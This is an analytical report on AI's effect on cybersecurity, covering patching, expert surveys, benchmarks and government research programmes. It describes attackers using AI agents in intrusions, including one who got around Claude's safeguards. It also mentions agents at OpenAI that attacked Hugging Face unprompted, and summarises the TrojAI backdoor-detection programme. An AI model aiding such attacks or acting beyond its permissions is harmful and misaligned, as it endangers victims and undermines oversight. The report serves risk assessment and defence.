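A simple model shows how much depends on those fixes. Suppose a program has *M* flaws. An attacker and a defender each independently find a share *p* of them, and a share *f* of the defender's fixes reach users before the attacker can exploit the flaws.

1. The attacker finds *M* · *p* flaws.
2. The defender has found a share *p* of those same flaws.
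3. A share *f* of the fixes for them arrive in time, which protects users from a share *f* · *p* of what the attacker found.
4. The attacker can therefore still use *M* · *p* · (1 − *f* · *p*) flaws.

With 1,000 flaws, the results are as follows:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Exposed flaws if every fix arrives in time | Exposed flaws if half the fixes arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
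| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |

If every fix arrives in time, improving both sides' tools first increases users' exposure and then reduces it, which fits the view that attackers gain now and defenders later. If only half of the fixes arrive in time, exposure keeps rising as the tools improve. Exposure peaks when *p* = 1/(2*f*), where *p* is the share of flaws that each side's tools find and *f* is the share of fixes that arrive in time, so further improvement never reduces exposure when *f* is one half or less. Tools that found every flaw would leave users safer than tools that found 10% only if more than about 91% of the fixes arrived in time.

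The model can also be used to estimate the value of early access. Suppose early access lets the defender find 90% of the flaws while the attacker finds 50%. If every fix arrives in time, the number of exposed flaws falls from 250 to 50. If half the fixes are late, it falls only from 375 to 275, so slow patching removes much of the benefit.

The assumption that the two sides search independently is doubtful. The duplicate reports that Rescorla mentions suggest that people with similar tools find similar flaws. Patching speed matters more when the two sides' findings overlap more. If both sides found exactly the same half of the flaws, timely fixes would leave none exposed, but 250 would stay exposed if half the fixes were late.

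The model also undercounts exposed flaws because it leaves out what attackers learn from fixes. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to see what the developer changed, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. A late fix therefore exposes a flaw even if only the defender had found it. If each side finds half the flaws and half the fixes are late, the number of exposed flaws rises from 375 to 500.

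Other assumptions limit what the figures can show. The model holds the number of flaws fixed, although developers keep writing code. It also counts all flaws equally, although attackers use few of them. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. But a determined attacker may need only one flaw, and could find 90 exposed flaws as useful as 250. The model also leaves out break-ins that need no software flaw. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes 83% of compromises to compromised identities, such as stolen login tokens.

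### Why there may be no single balance

The share of fixes that arrive in time varies greatly between organisations. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that rely heavily on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to follow good practice. It accepts that some well-equipped companies may be able to use AI to prove mathematically that their software is correct, but argues that debates about such methods have little relevance to most companies.

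Lohn thinks it is probably neither feasible nor desirable to define a single offence–defence balance. He considered how several levels of AI progress would affect the 18 arguments he had collected and 48 other claims about conflict between computer networks. He identified 44 ways he expects AI to change such conflict, some favouring attackers and others defenders. He calls the individual assessments preliminary and uncertain.

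CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn works, gives examples of how AI could help either side. AI could make networks larger and harder to defend, but it could reduce the number of connections defenders have to watch. It could replace known human weaknesses, but organisations that remove manual controls may find it harder to keep working during an attack. CSET thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with new flaws and tactics. Defenders could then use their ability to slow intruders down. Withers also considers the outcome open, because decisions about research and deployment will influence it.

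These arguments count against any claim that AI favours attackers or defenders everywhere, but it can still favour one side in particular cases. A small hospital that runs old software and faces criminals who exploit published flaws is probably worse off than before. A browser maker with full-time security staff, early access to models and a way to update most of its users quickly may already be better off. The National Academies' near-term forecast is easiest to defend as a claim about the average organisation, which is more like the hospital than the browser maker.

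### AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attackers have given AI more of their work since 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025 and believes was run by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, but only a small number of the attacks succeeded. According to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026), Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people set objectives and made the key decisions.

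Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and accessed 400 million records, according to the security company Check Point. Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers, and GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data to suggest what to attack next. Claude repeatedly questioned whether the requests were legitimate, but the attacker eventually got around its safeguards.

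Attacks using AI can cost very little. Origo's *AI-támadás* (2026) reports on a criminal campaign that the security company Gambit traced back to July 2026. One open-source agent looked for flaws in websites, another tried to exploit them, and a third coordinated the work and chose next steps. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker got into at least 27 organisations. Over the whole campaign, the attacker planted card-stealing code on at least 119 websites and took more than 600,000 valid card numbers from two companies. In the cases Gambit examined closely, the AI cost of probing a target averaged $25.46.

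At that price, a shop could afford to have the same tools check its own website, so Withers's worry about expensive computing doesn't yet apply to simple flaws. It may apply to harder targets, but attackers don't always pay for their computing. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes cases in which intruders ran up more than $100,000 of AI charges in a day on a victim's account.

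Google's threat researchers said in September 2026 that they had not yet seen attackers use a fully automated pipeline against real targets, but in November they described one. They found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Victims' data on the server suggested an interest in French websites. This method of learning from fixes is what makes late patching so harmful in the model. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* (2026) reports that Google also refers to a campaign, probably AI-assisted, that targeted hundreds of organisations four days after two flaws in the print software PaperCut became known.

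However, attacks within days of a flaw's disclosure are not new. Google Cloud saw them in the earlier React2Shell incident, which involved a flaw in a popular software framework. Nobody has measured how many of the 2026 break-ins would have happened without AI, which is needed to estimate the risk AI adds. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale. The added risk therefore seems to come mainly from the number of targets one person can attack.

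Attackers may also gain an advantage because more people can attack. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) claims that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals.

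Nicholas Butts, Microsoft's director of AI and cybersecurity policy, is more cautious, saying in NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that state-backed attackers experimenting with AI are still far from matching the best humans. But Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers at finding flaws, so attackers' current results may depend more on which models they have and how well they use them than on what AI can do.

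New kinds of attack have appeared too, though less often. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case where the company believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no fix available. Google found the exploit first and may have prevented its wide use. Zero-day exploits rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August. One month is too little to establish a trend, and the count doesn't separate exploits that AI helped to write.

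All this evidence overrepresents attackers who made mistakes. The operator of exploit_agent left a server open to anyone, and Google says current attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed. More careful attackers may not appear in the reports. Failed attacks are also hard to count, so the known cases don't show how often attacks succeed. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models, and these companies benefit when customers decide they need AI for defence. But the FBI has no product to sell, and the reports are fairly consistent about what attackers are doing.

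### The cost of patching in a hurry

Faster patching also has a drawback, which drew attention during a run of outages in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article published by KSL, gives the dates. Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed on 11 November. On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems on 17 November.

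Only the NSA's outage has a fairly direct link to AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, did not "come back up" after staff patched them. The agency said only that its internal network went offline during scheduled routine maintenance.

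Microsoft blamed its outage on a recent server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not the cause. Apple blamed an internal update. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists overloaded old equipment at the aviation agency and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase as causes. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. The cluster of outages is therefore weak evidence that AI-driven patching broke these services.

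There is better evidence that patching has become riskier in general. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, which sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that organisations install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. Defenders also lose time to false alarms. After PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws in October, hundreds of AI-written exploits that didn't work appeared online, and people had to check each one.

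Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser and now a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers, although she agrees that patching on this scale can cause problems. Both may be right, since Cappos is comparing two technical tasks and Neuberger is judging the overall effect.

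For each patch, an organisation has to weigh the risk of installing it untested against the risk of being attacked while testing it. Suppose installing a patch untested carries a 2% chance of an outage that would cost $500,000, for an expected cost of $10,000. A week of testing would remove that risk but leave the flaw open. If a successful attack would cost $2 million, waiting is cheaper only if the chance of one that week is below 0.5%. The chance is probably lower than that for a typical flaw, since attackers are known to have used only about 1.4% of those disclosed in 2026, but it may well be higher for a flaw they are already exploiting. Tools like exploit_agent make the decision harder because releasing a patch can itself trigger an attack.

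## How reliable the assessments are

An organisation deciding whether to patch quickly or test first needs an estimate of the risk, and it often gets a label such as "high". An assessor chooses the label by describing a harm, estimating how likely and how serious it is, and finding the matching level on a scale. Careful assessors can still give the same system different labels, because they may use different evidence or define the levels differently.

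### From evidence to a label

Assessors rely on five main kinds of evidence. The table shows what they could learn from each about an agent that handles a company's email.

| Evidence | What an assessor can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion | Whether specialists expect such agents to leak email | Whether the specialists are right |
| Attack testing | Whether a planted instruction makes this agent forward a message | How often criminals will try it |
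| Benchmarks | How the agent's model compares with others on the same tasks | How the model behaves with this company's tools and data |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong elsewhere | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
| Numerical models | How the expected loss changes when one estimate changes | Whether the estimates are right |

Saeri and colleagues explain in detail how they turned their panel's opinions into numbers. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each of these, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares of points on each level, the average severity is

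1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

Average severity can hide differences in the chance of catastrophe. An expert who puts every point on level 3 and one who splits the points equally between negligible and catastrophic both produce an average of 3, but the second expects a 50% chance of catastrophe. The panel's results show this problem to a lesser degree. Average severity was almost the same for false information (3.44) as for weapons and cyberattacks (3.49), but the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for the first and 21.0% for the second. A government preparing for disasters would learn more from those probabilities than from the ranking by average severity.

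The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year.

### Four surveys

Two other surveys give context for the views of security specialists. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security deserves funding. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI researchers of all kinds.

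| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | September to November 2025 | 272 experts on AI risk in 37 countries | How much harm will each of 24 risks cause by 2030? | At least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of them, without new safeguards |
| Potter and colleagues | Published in 2025 | At most 46 people per question | Will AI benefit attackers or defenders more? | Attackers over two years, near parity over ten |
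| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 researchers | Which of 105 research areas are important, and could $10 million advance them? | Tests of dangerous abilities and monitoring of agents rank near the top |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | How do AI's benefits compare with its risks, and what worries you most? | 87% think the benefits match or outweigh the risks |

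### How the Delphi panel rated attacks on AI systems

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study separates the use of AI in attacks from attacks on AI systems. Of the 272 experts, 103 claimed expertise in attacks on AI systems. Such attacks were not among the five risks with the highest average severity. The panel put the chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10% if governments and companies made "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk, compared with 12% for weapons and cyberattacks under the same assumption.

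The panel therefore seems to have worried more about people using AI as a weapon than about attacks on AI systems. But the weapons category also includes biological, chemical and nuclear arms, so the comparison is not only about computer security. Somewhat different groups of experts also produced the two figures.

Smaller losses can be frequent even when the chance of catastrophe is low. One panellist expected substantial incidents to remain common even with good safeguards, because organisations would keep adding AI systems. Safeguards would mainly reduce the rare disasters, such as an attack that spread through critical services.

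The experts also disagreed about who should prevent these attacks. For nearly all the risks, the typical panellist considered developers of general-purpose models highly or primarily responsible. One dissenter called this "wrong-headed" for attacks on AI systems. They argued that the vulnerability lies in the whole system rather than the model, that nobody expects a system to secure itself, and that whoever deploys the model must therefore protect it. On this view, a developer that also runs its model as a service would be responsible as a deployer.

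Another panellist blamed the models, which process every prompt the same way whoever wrote it. The panellist thought that only external safeguards could help and that these would sometimes fail. Both comments can be right. If a planted instruction makes a procurement agent pay a criminal, the developer supplied a model that could not reliably reject the instruction, and the company gave that model access to its money.

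Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability to act and causal influence but asked for only one score, so the survey could not separate the three. They consider the disagreement largely a matter of values, so more data about attacks would not settle it.

### How much the attacker–defender survey can support

Potter and colleagues asked respondents to rate the future balance from 0, where only attackers benefit from AI, to 100, where only defenders do. The 35 who answered gave an average of 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8 for ten.

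The ten-year forecasts averaged close to parity, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so many respondents expected one side to have a clear advantage. Even for the next two years, about 29% expected defenders to gain more than attackers. One of them argued that AI could automate basic precautions, such as filtering phishing emails and fixing known flaws, which would stop most attacks.

If the 35 people were a random sample of security experts, the two-year average would favour attackers even after allowing for a margin of error of about nine points. The ten-year average could be anywhere from about 41 to 59, so either side could have a modest advantage.

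The sample was not random, because participants passed the survey on to people they knew (snowball sampling), and colleagues often share opinions. Of the 129 people who opened the survey, 34 finished it. Among the 43 who stated their experience in cyber security, 22 had three years or less and 14 had more than ten. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people in the field expected attackers to gain first, but it can't show how large that majority is.

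### Security specialists and other AI researchers

Respondents to Potter and colleagues' survey thought AI was already more useful for attack than for defence. On a five-point scale, they rated its effectiveness at 3.2 for attacking computer systems and 2.7 for defending them. The difference was larger for attacks on people, such as impersonation, where they rated it 3.7 for attack and 2.4 for defence.

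AI researchers are generally optimistic about AI as a whole. Only 9% of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought its risks outweighed its benefits. This doesn't conflict with the view that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because a technology can do that and still benefit most people.

The groups also share some worries. When AI researchers chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, the most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%. In the Delphi study, 26.8% of the panel put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, a larger share than for any other risk.

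Those percentages are not directly comparable, because the Delphi panel could choose three risks while the AI researchers named one worry, the categories differ, and the surveys took place more than a year apart. They therefore do not show that risk experts worry two or three times as much about attacks as AI researchers do. To compare the groups, someone would have to ask both the same question at the same time.

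O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking experts for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that the answers hide how uncertain and divided researchers are. This is a fair criticism of a single average, but Saeri and colleagues reduce the problem by publishing whole distributions and the experts' reasons. An organisation with a limited budget also needs some way to rank its risks. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, says in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that the results identify risks experts consider worth attention now, not events that will definitely happen.

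### Who answered and who paid

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer surveys about its risks. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues' nominations, 163 took part. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. The researchers also note that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

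O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each research area, and encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew. Many respondents were therefore judging the importance of their own work, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and suitable for funding.

A single rating could also change the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could bring within two years. Research on how abilities emerge as models grow ranked first, with a score of 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25, but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have scored 19.83 and ranked third.

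The $10 million limit affected the ranking as well. Respondents considered several kinds of security engineering very important, including access control and supply chain protection, but did not think $10 million would achieve much in them, so a low rank for such work may only mean that it is expensive.

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that is the share who started the survey, and about 5.3% finished it. With 4,260 usable responses, chance has little effect on the percentages, but selection could still skew them because the researchers who ignored the email may hold different views.

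The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work there. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists risk practitioners from financial services among the experts. The panel rated finance as one of the three most vulnerable sectors. That rating may well be correct, since criminals have obvious reasons to attack banks. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the analysis, and they have published the data, so outsiders can check whether the result depends on particular groups of experts.

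### Vague terms and old answers

Surveys sometimes define the same word differently. O'Brien and colleagues defined "severe harm" as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. On the Delphi scale, "severe" financial losses run from $100 million to $10 billion. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would be severe on the Delphi scale but not under O'Brien and colleagues' definition.

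Some Delphi panellists were unsure what they were measuring. One asked whether the harm from AI meant all harm involving its use or only the marginal harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without AI. The answer could change a rating substantially. For example, if AI were involved in $20 billion of fraud a year and criminals would have stolen $18 billion anyway, the marginal harm would be $2 billion.

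Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic mitigations" undefined to avoid steering the experts towards a particular policy. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different measures. The experts thought mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, but it is unclear which measures would achieve this.

The study defines "consensus" in two ways. Both definitions require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% to match the median exactly, whereas the supplement requires more than 50%.

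The answers also age quickly. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, five months before Firefox 150 fixed the 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. One panellist doubted that AI tools could create their own goals yet, though developers might be privately testing some that could. In July 2026, agents in private testing at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Such events could raise or lower the panel's ratings, because better models also help defenders. Either way, the ratings are best read as a record of opinion in late 2025.

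### Why test scores disagree

Tests avoid some of these problems because they measure what a model does. But the National Academies report found that there is no accepted measure of AI's cyber capability. Results that Potter and colleagues collected for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | Task | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| CyberMetric | Answer 2,000 questions about security | 91.25% |
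| AutoPenBench, assisted | Break into test systems with help | 64% |
| AutoPenBench, autonomous | Break into test systems alone | 21% |
| CyBench | Solve hacking puzzles without guidance | 12.5% |
| SecCodePLT | Carry out a complete attack | 0.2% |

An assessor could call the model an expert based on the top row or harmless based on the bottom row. The scores are too old to describe current models, but an assessment still depends on which tasks are tested. Knowing how an attack works is easier than carrying it out, and a model that can't carry out an attack alone may still help a person who can correct its mistakes. Potter and colleagues therefore want tests to measure how much AI improves a human attacker's results, as well as what AI can do alone.

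The 0.2% also assumes that the attacker doesn't retry failed steps. Potter and colleagues multiplied the model's success rates at five steps of an attack, but a real attacker can often repeat a step that fails. A model that succeeded 29% of the time at every step would also complete all five about 0.2% of the time with one try at each. With three independent tries at each step, that would rise to about 11%.

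Flawed benchmark tasks can make models look weaker or stronger than they are. Potter and colleagues report that some tasks in the hacking benchmark InterCode-CTF are broken or impossible, which lowers scores. Other tasks may have an unintended shortcut, which raises them. Some benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers, so grading mistakes affect the score. Automatically collected examples of vulnerable code often include code with no security flaw, so a model can lose points for a correct answer.

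### From a test to a real application

A good benchmark score doesn't fully show how a model will perform in a product. Developers often test a model in a small, simple environment, with a clear task and no one trying to stop it. A company that deploys the model adds its own tools, permissions, data and staff, which can make an attack harder or easier. For example, a firewall may block the attack, or the model may be able to read a file of passwords that no test included.

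Potter and colleagues found few good benchmarks for the later stages of an attack, such as installing malicious software and controlling it remotely. Testers can therefore measure fairly well whether a model finds a flaw, but less well whether an attacker could use that flaw to steal a customer database unnoticed.

The researchers suggest copying a working system into a controlled environment and testing the AI there. For the email agent, the company could build a copy with invented messages but the same tools and permissions, then have testers try to extract the messages. Testing the live system would be more realistic, but it could break the law or harm customers. Even a good copy goes out of date when the company adds a tool or the provider changes the model.

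Incident records come from real applications, but they often lack the details an assessor needs. Potter and colleagues note that most reports describe the final damage but not the steps where attackers used AI. Trends are also hard to interpret. They cite a 135% rise in advanced social engineering attacks between January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests a link, but the number of attacks can change from month to month for many reasons, and the figure doesn't show how many attackers used ChatGPT.

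### What a numerical model adds

A numerical model combines such evidence into an estimate of loss. A simple model of attacks on a group of companies might use four estimates as inputs. The figures here are invented.

1. There are 200 attackers.
2. Each makes ten attempts a year.
3. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success.
4. A successful attack costs $100,000.

If 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000, the expected loss is 200 × 10 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $4 million a year. Every number in this calculation may be wrong. The number of attackers and the number of attempts could each be off by a factor of two, the chance of success by a factor of five, and the cost by a factor of three. If all four errors went in the same direction, the annual loss could be as low as about $67,000 or as high as $240 million.

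If the errors are independent, they would partly cancel, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a typical range of about $450,000 to $35 million, or a factor of nine either way. Knowing the exact number of attackers would reduce that factor only to about eight, but knowing the exact chance of success would reduce it to about four. In this example, an assessor should therefore fund realistic attack tests before funding work to count attackers.

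To estimate the chance of success, an assessor has to convert a benchmark score into a prediction about real companies. No accepted method exists for this, and Potter and colleagues list the relationship between benchmarks and real risk as an open research question.

Such a model is more reliable for comparing situations than for predicting totals. If a new AI system raises an attack's chance of success from 2% to 3%, the expected loss rises by half, regardless of the number of attackers or the cost of an attack. An assessor can be fairly confident in that ratio if AI changes nothing else. But AI may also attract more attackers and let each make more attempts. If both numbers doubled, the expected loss would be six times as large rather than 1.5 times.

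Assessors can also ask AI models to supply the estimates, which is much cheaper than assembling a panel. But repeated answers from similar models tend to contain the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* estimators have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent estimators. With a correlation of 0.6, a hundred AI estimators are worth fewer than two independent ones, and a thousand are hardly better. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth about nine.

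Human panels can also lose independence. Between rounds, Saeri and colleagues' experts received AI-written summaries of the panel's comments, and a misleading summary could push many of them in the same direction. A different kind of evidence, such as an attack test on a copy of the system, would usually make an estimate more reliable than another hundred opinions formed in the same way would.

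## What governments fund and test

Governments often fund attack tests and expert panels in AI security, so their agencies influence which risks researchers study and how well they study them.

### What national security research policy covers

National security research policy is the set of rules on funding, access, secrecy and disclosure that governments use to steer research for national security reasons. It differs from AI product regulation, which controls what companies may sell or release, and from protecting laboratories against espionage, which is meant to stop a rival from stealing a model's weights.

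Suppose a company develops a model that is very good at finding software flaws. If a government pays a university to study how attackers could deceive the model, it is making research policy. If it forbids the company to export the model, it is regulating a product, and if it helps guard the computers that hold the model's weights, it is protecting a laboratory.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the department's testing centre seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline. A government can use the results of such a test both for research and to justify restricting the product.

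### How a threat becomes a research programme

Research agencies usually turn a threat into a technical problem and pay several teams to work on it. DARPA did this for flaws in ordinary software with the AI Cyber Challenge and TRACTOR. In 2019 it announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to address attacks on models. GARD funded defences against adversarial examples, and its teams released software that other researchers could use to test their own defences. In a later programme, SABER, specialists attack AI systems meant for the battlefield, where an enemy would have to fool the whole system and not just a model in a laboratory.

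The UK announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with an initial £8.22 million of government money. The laboratory brings together intelligence agencies, universities and companies to study how hostile states could use AI or attack it.

Much more is publicly known about TrojAI, the programme on backdoors at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives an example of what worried the agency, a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing but has a backdoor that makes it classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

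Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, trace the programme from its announcement in February 2019 to its final report in January 2026. IARPA wanted detectors that could inspect a finished model, because many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. It left methods for finding poisoned documents in training data outside the programme. Each round of the competition worked roughly as follows:

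1. The evaluators, including staff of NIST, trained a large set of models and put backdoors in some of them.
2. The competing teams received some of these models, with labels, and used them to develop a detector.
3. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which the evaluators ran on models the team had never seen.
4. The scores went on a public leaderboard.

One of the main scores was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

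Two kinds of detector did well. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast, but the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger from a model's behaviour, takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

### What seven years of work on backdoors achieved

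In a 2024 round on large language models, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. The evaluators later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less dependable backdoors, and in the worst case the score fell to about the level of guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. Still, an attacker isn't bound by the 95% threshold and might prefer a backdoor that works half the time if it is harder to find. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors had much less effect, with a median fall in score of less than 0.05.

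The teams also found that clean models can behave as if they had backdoors. For example, a model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. Such "natural" backdoors cause false alarms, which can far outnumber correct ones when planted backdoors are rare. If one in 1,000 downloaded models has a planted backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of clean models, about 98% of its alarms will be false. Some of those false alarms would still be useful because they would point to real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

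Reese and colleagues acknowledge what the programme did not achieve. Nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. Detectors often became too specialised for the round they were built for, and a method that worked on images usually needed a lot of new work before it could handle text. Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete.

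The programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than seven billion parameters, which leaves out most of the systems that organisations now worry about. One reason is that the field changed faster than the programme. When IARPA planned TrojAI in 2019, image classifiers were the obvious target. Its teams could start working on large language models only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, so companies' decisions about access also influenced what a government programme could study. Reese and colleagues write that the programme seems to be ending too soon, although DARPA and IARPA plan to continue the work in other programmes.

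### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

Governments also influence research through permanent institutions. The UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025.

The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

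In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as complaining that people had used national security as a guise for "censorship and regulations". The centre's new tasks included helping companies write voluntary security standards, testing models for abilities that could threaten national security, and looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems. Its named priorities were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

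The new names are better evidence of what ministers wanted than of what the staff do. Two sources familiar with CAISI told Transformer that the center was still testing and researching leading models, as it had since the Biden administration created it.

The US centre, still better known as CAISI, has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports. That order is probably the reason for the new name.

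### What CAISI tests and who listens

CAISI depends on companies' cooperation because it cannot require them to provide their models. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

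NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes evaluations before and after a model's release. When it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than what its safeguards allow. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. NIST says the results lead to voluntary product improvements, so companies are not required to act on them.

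Few university researchers could get such access. But CAISI is small for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's figure for 2026 is about $15 million, which includes half of a two-year loan. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. A bill before Congress in the summer would have raised CAISI's funding to $20 million, and an early draft of another would have authorised $100 million.

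In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

Transformer argues that the tests have had little influence on decisions. CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable. The companies' documents for those models and for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because companies don't have to publish everything testers tell them, and classified findings would not appear in a public document.

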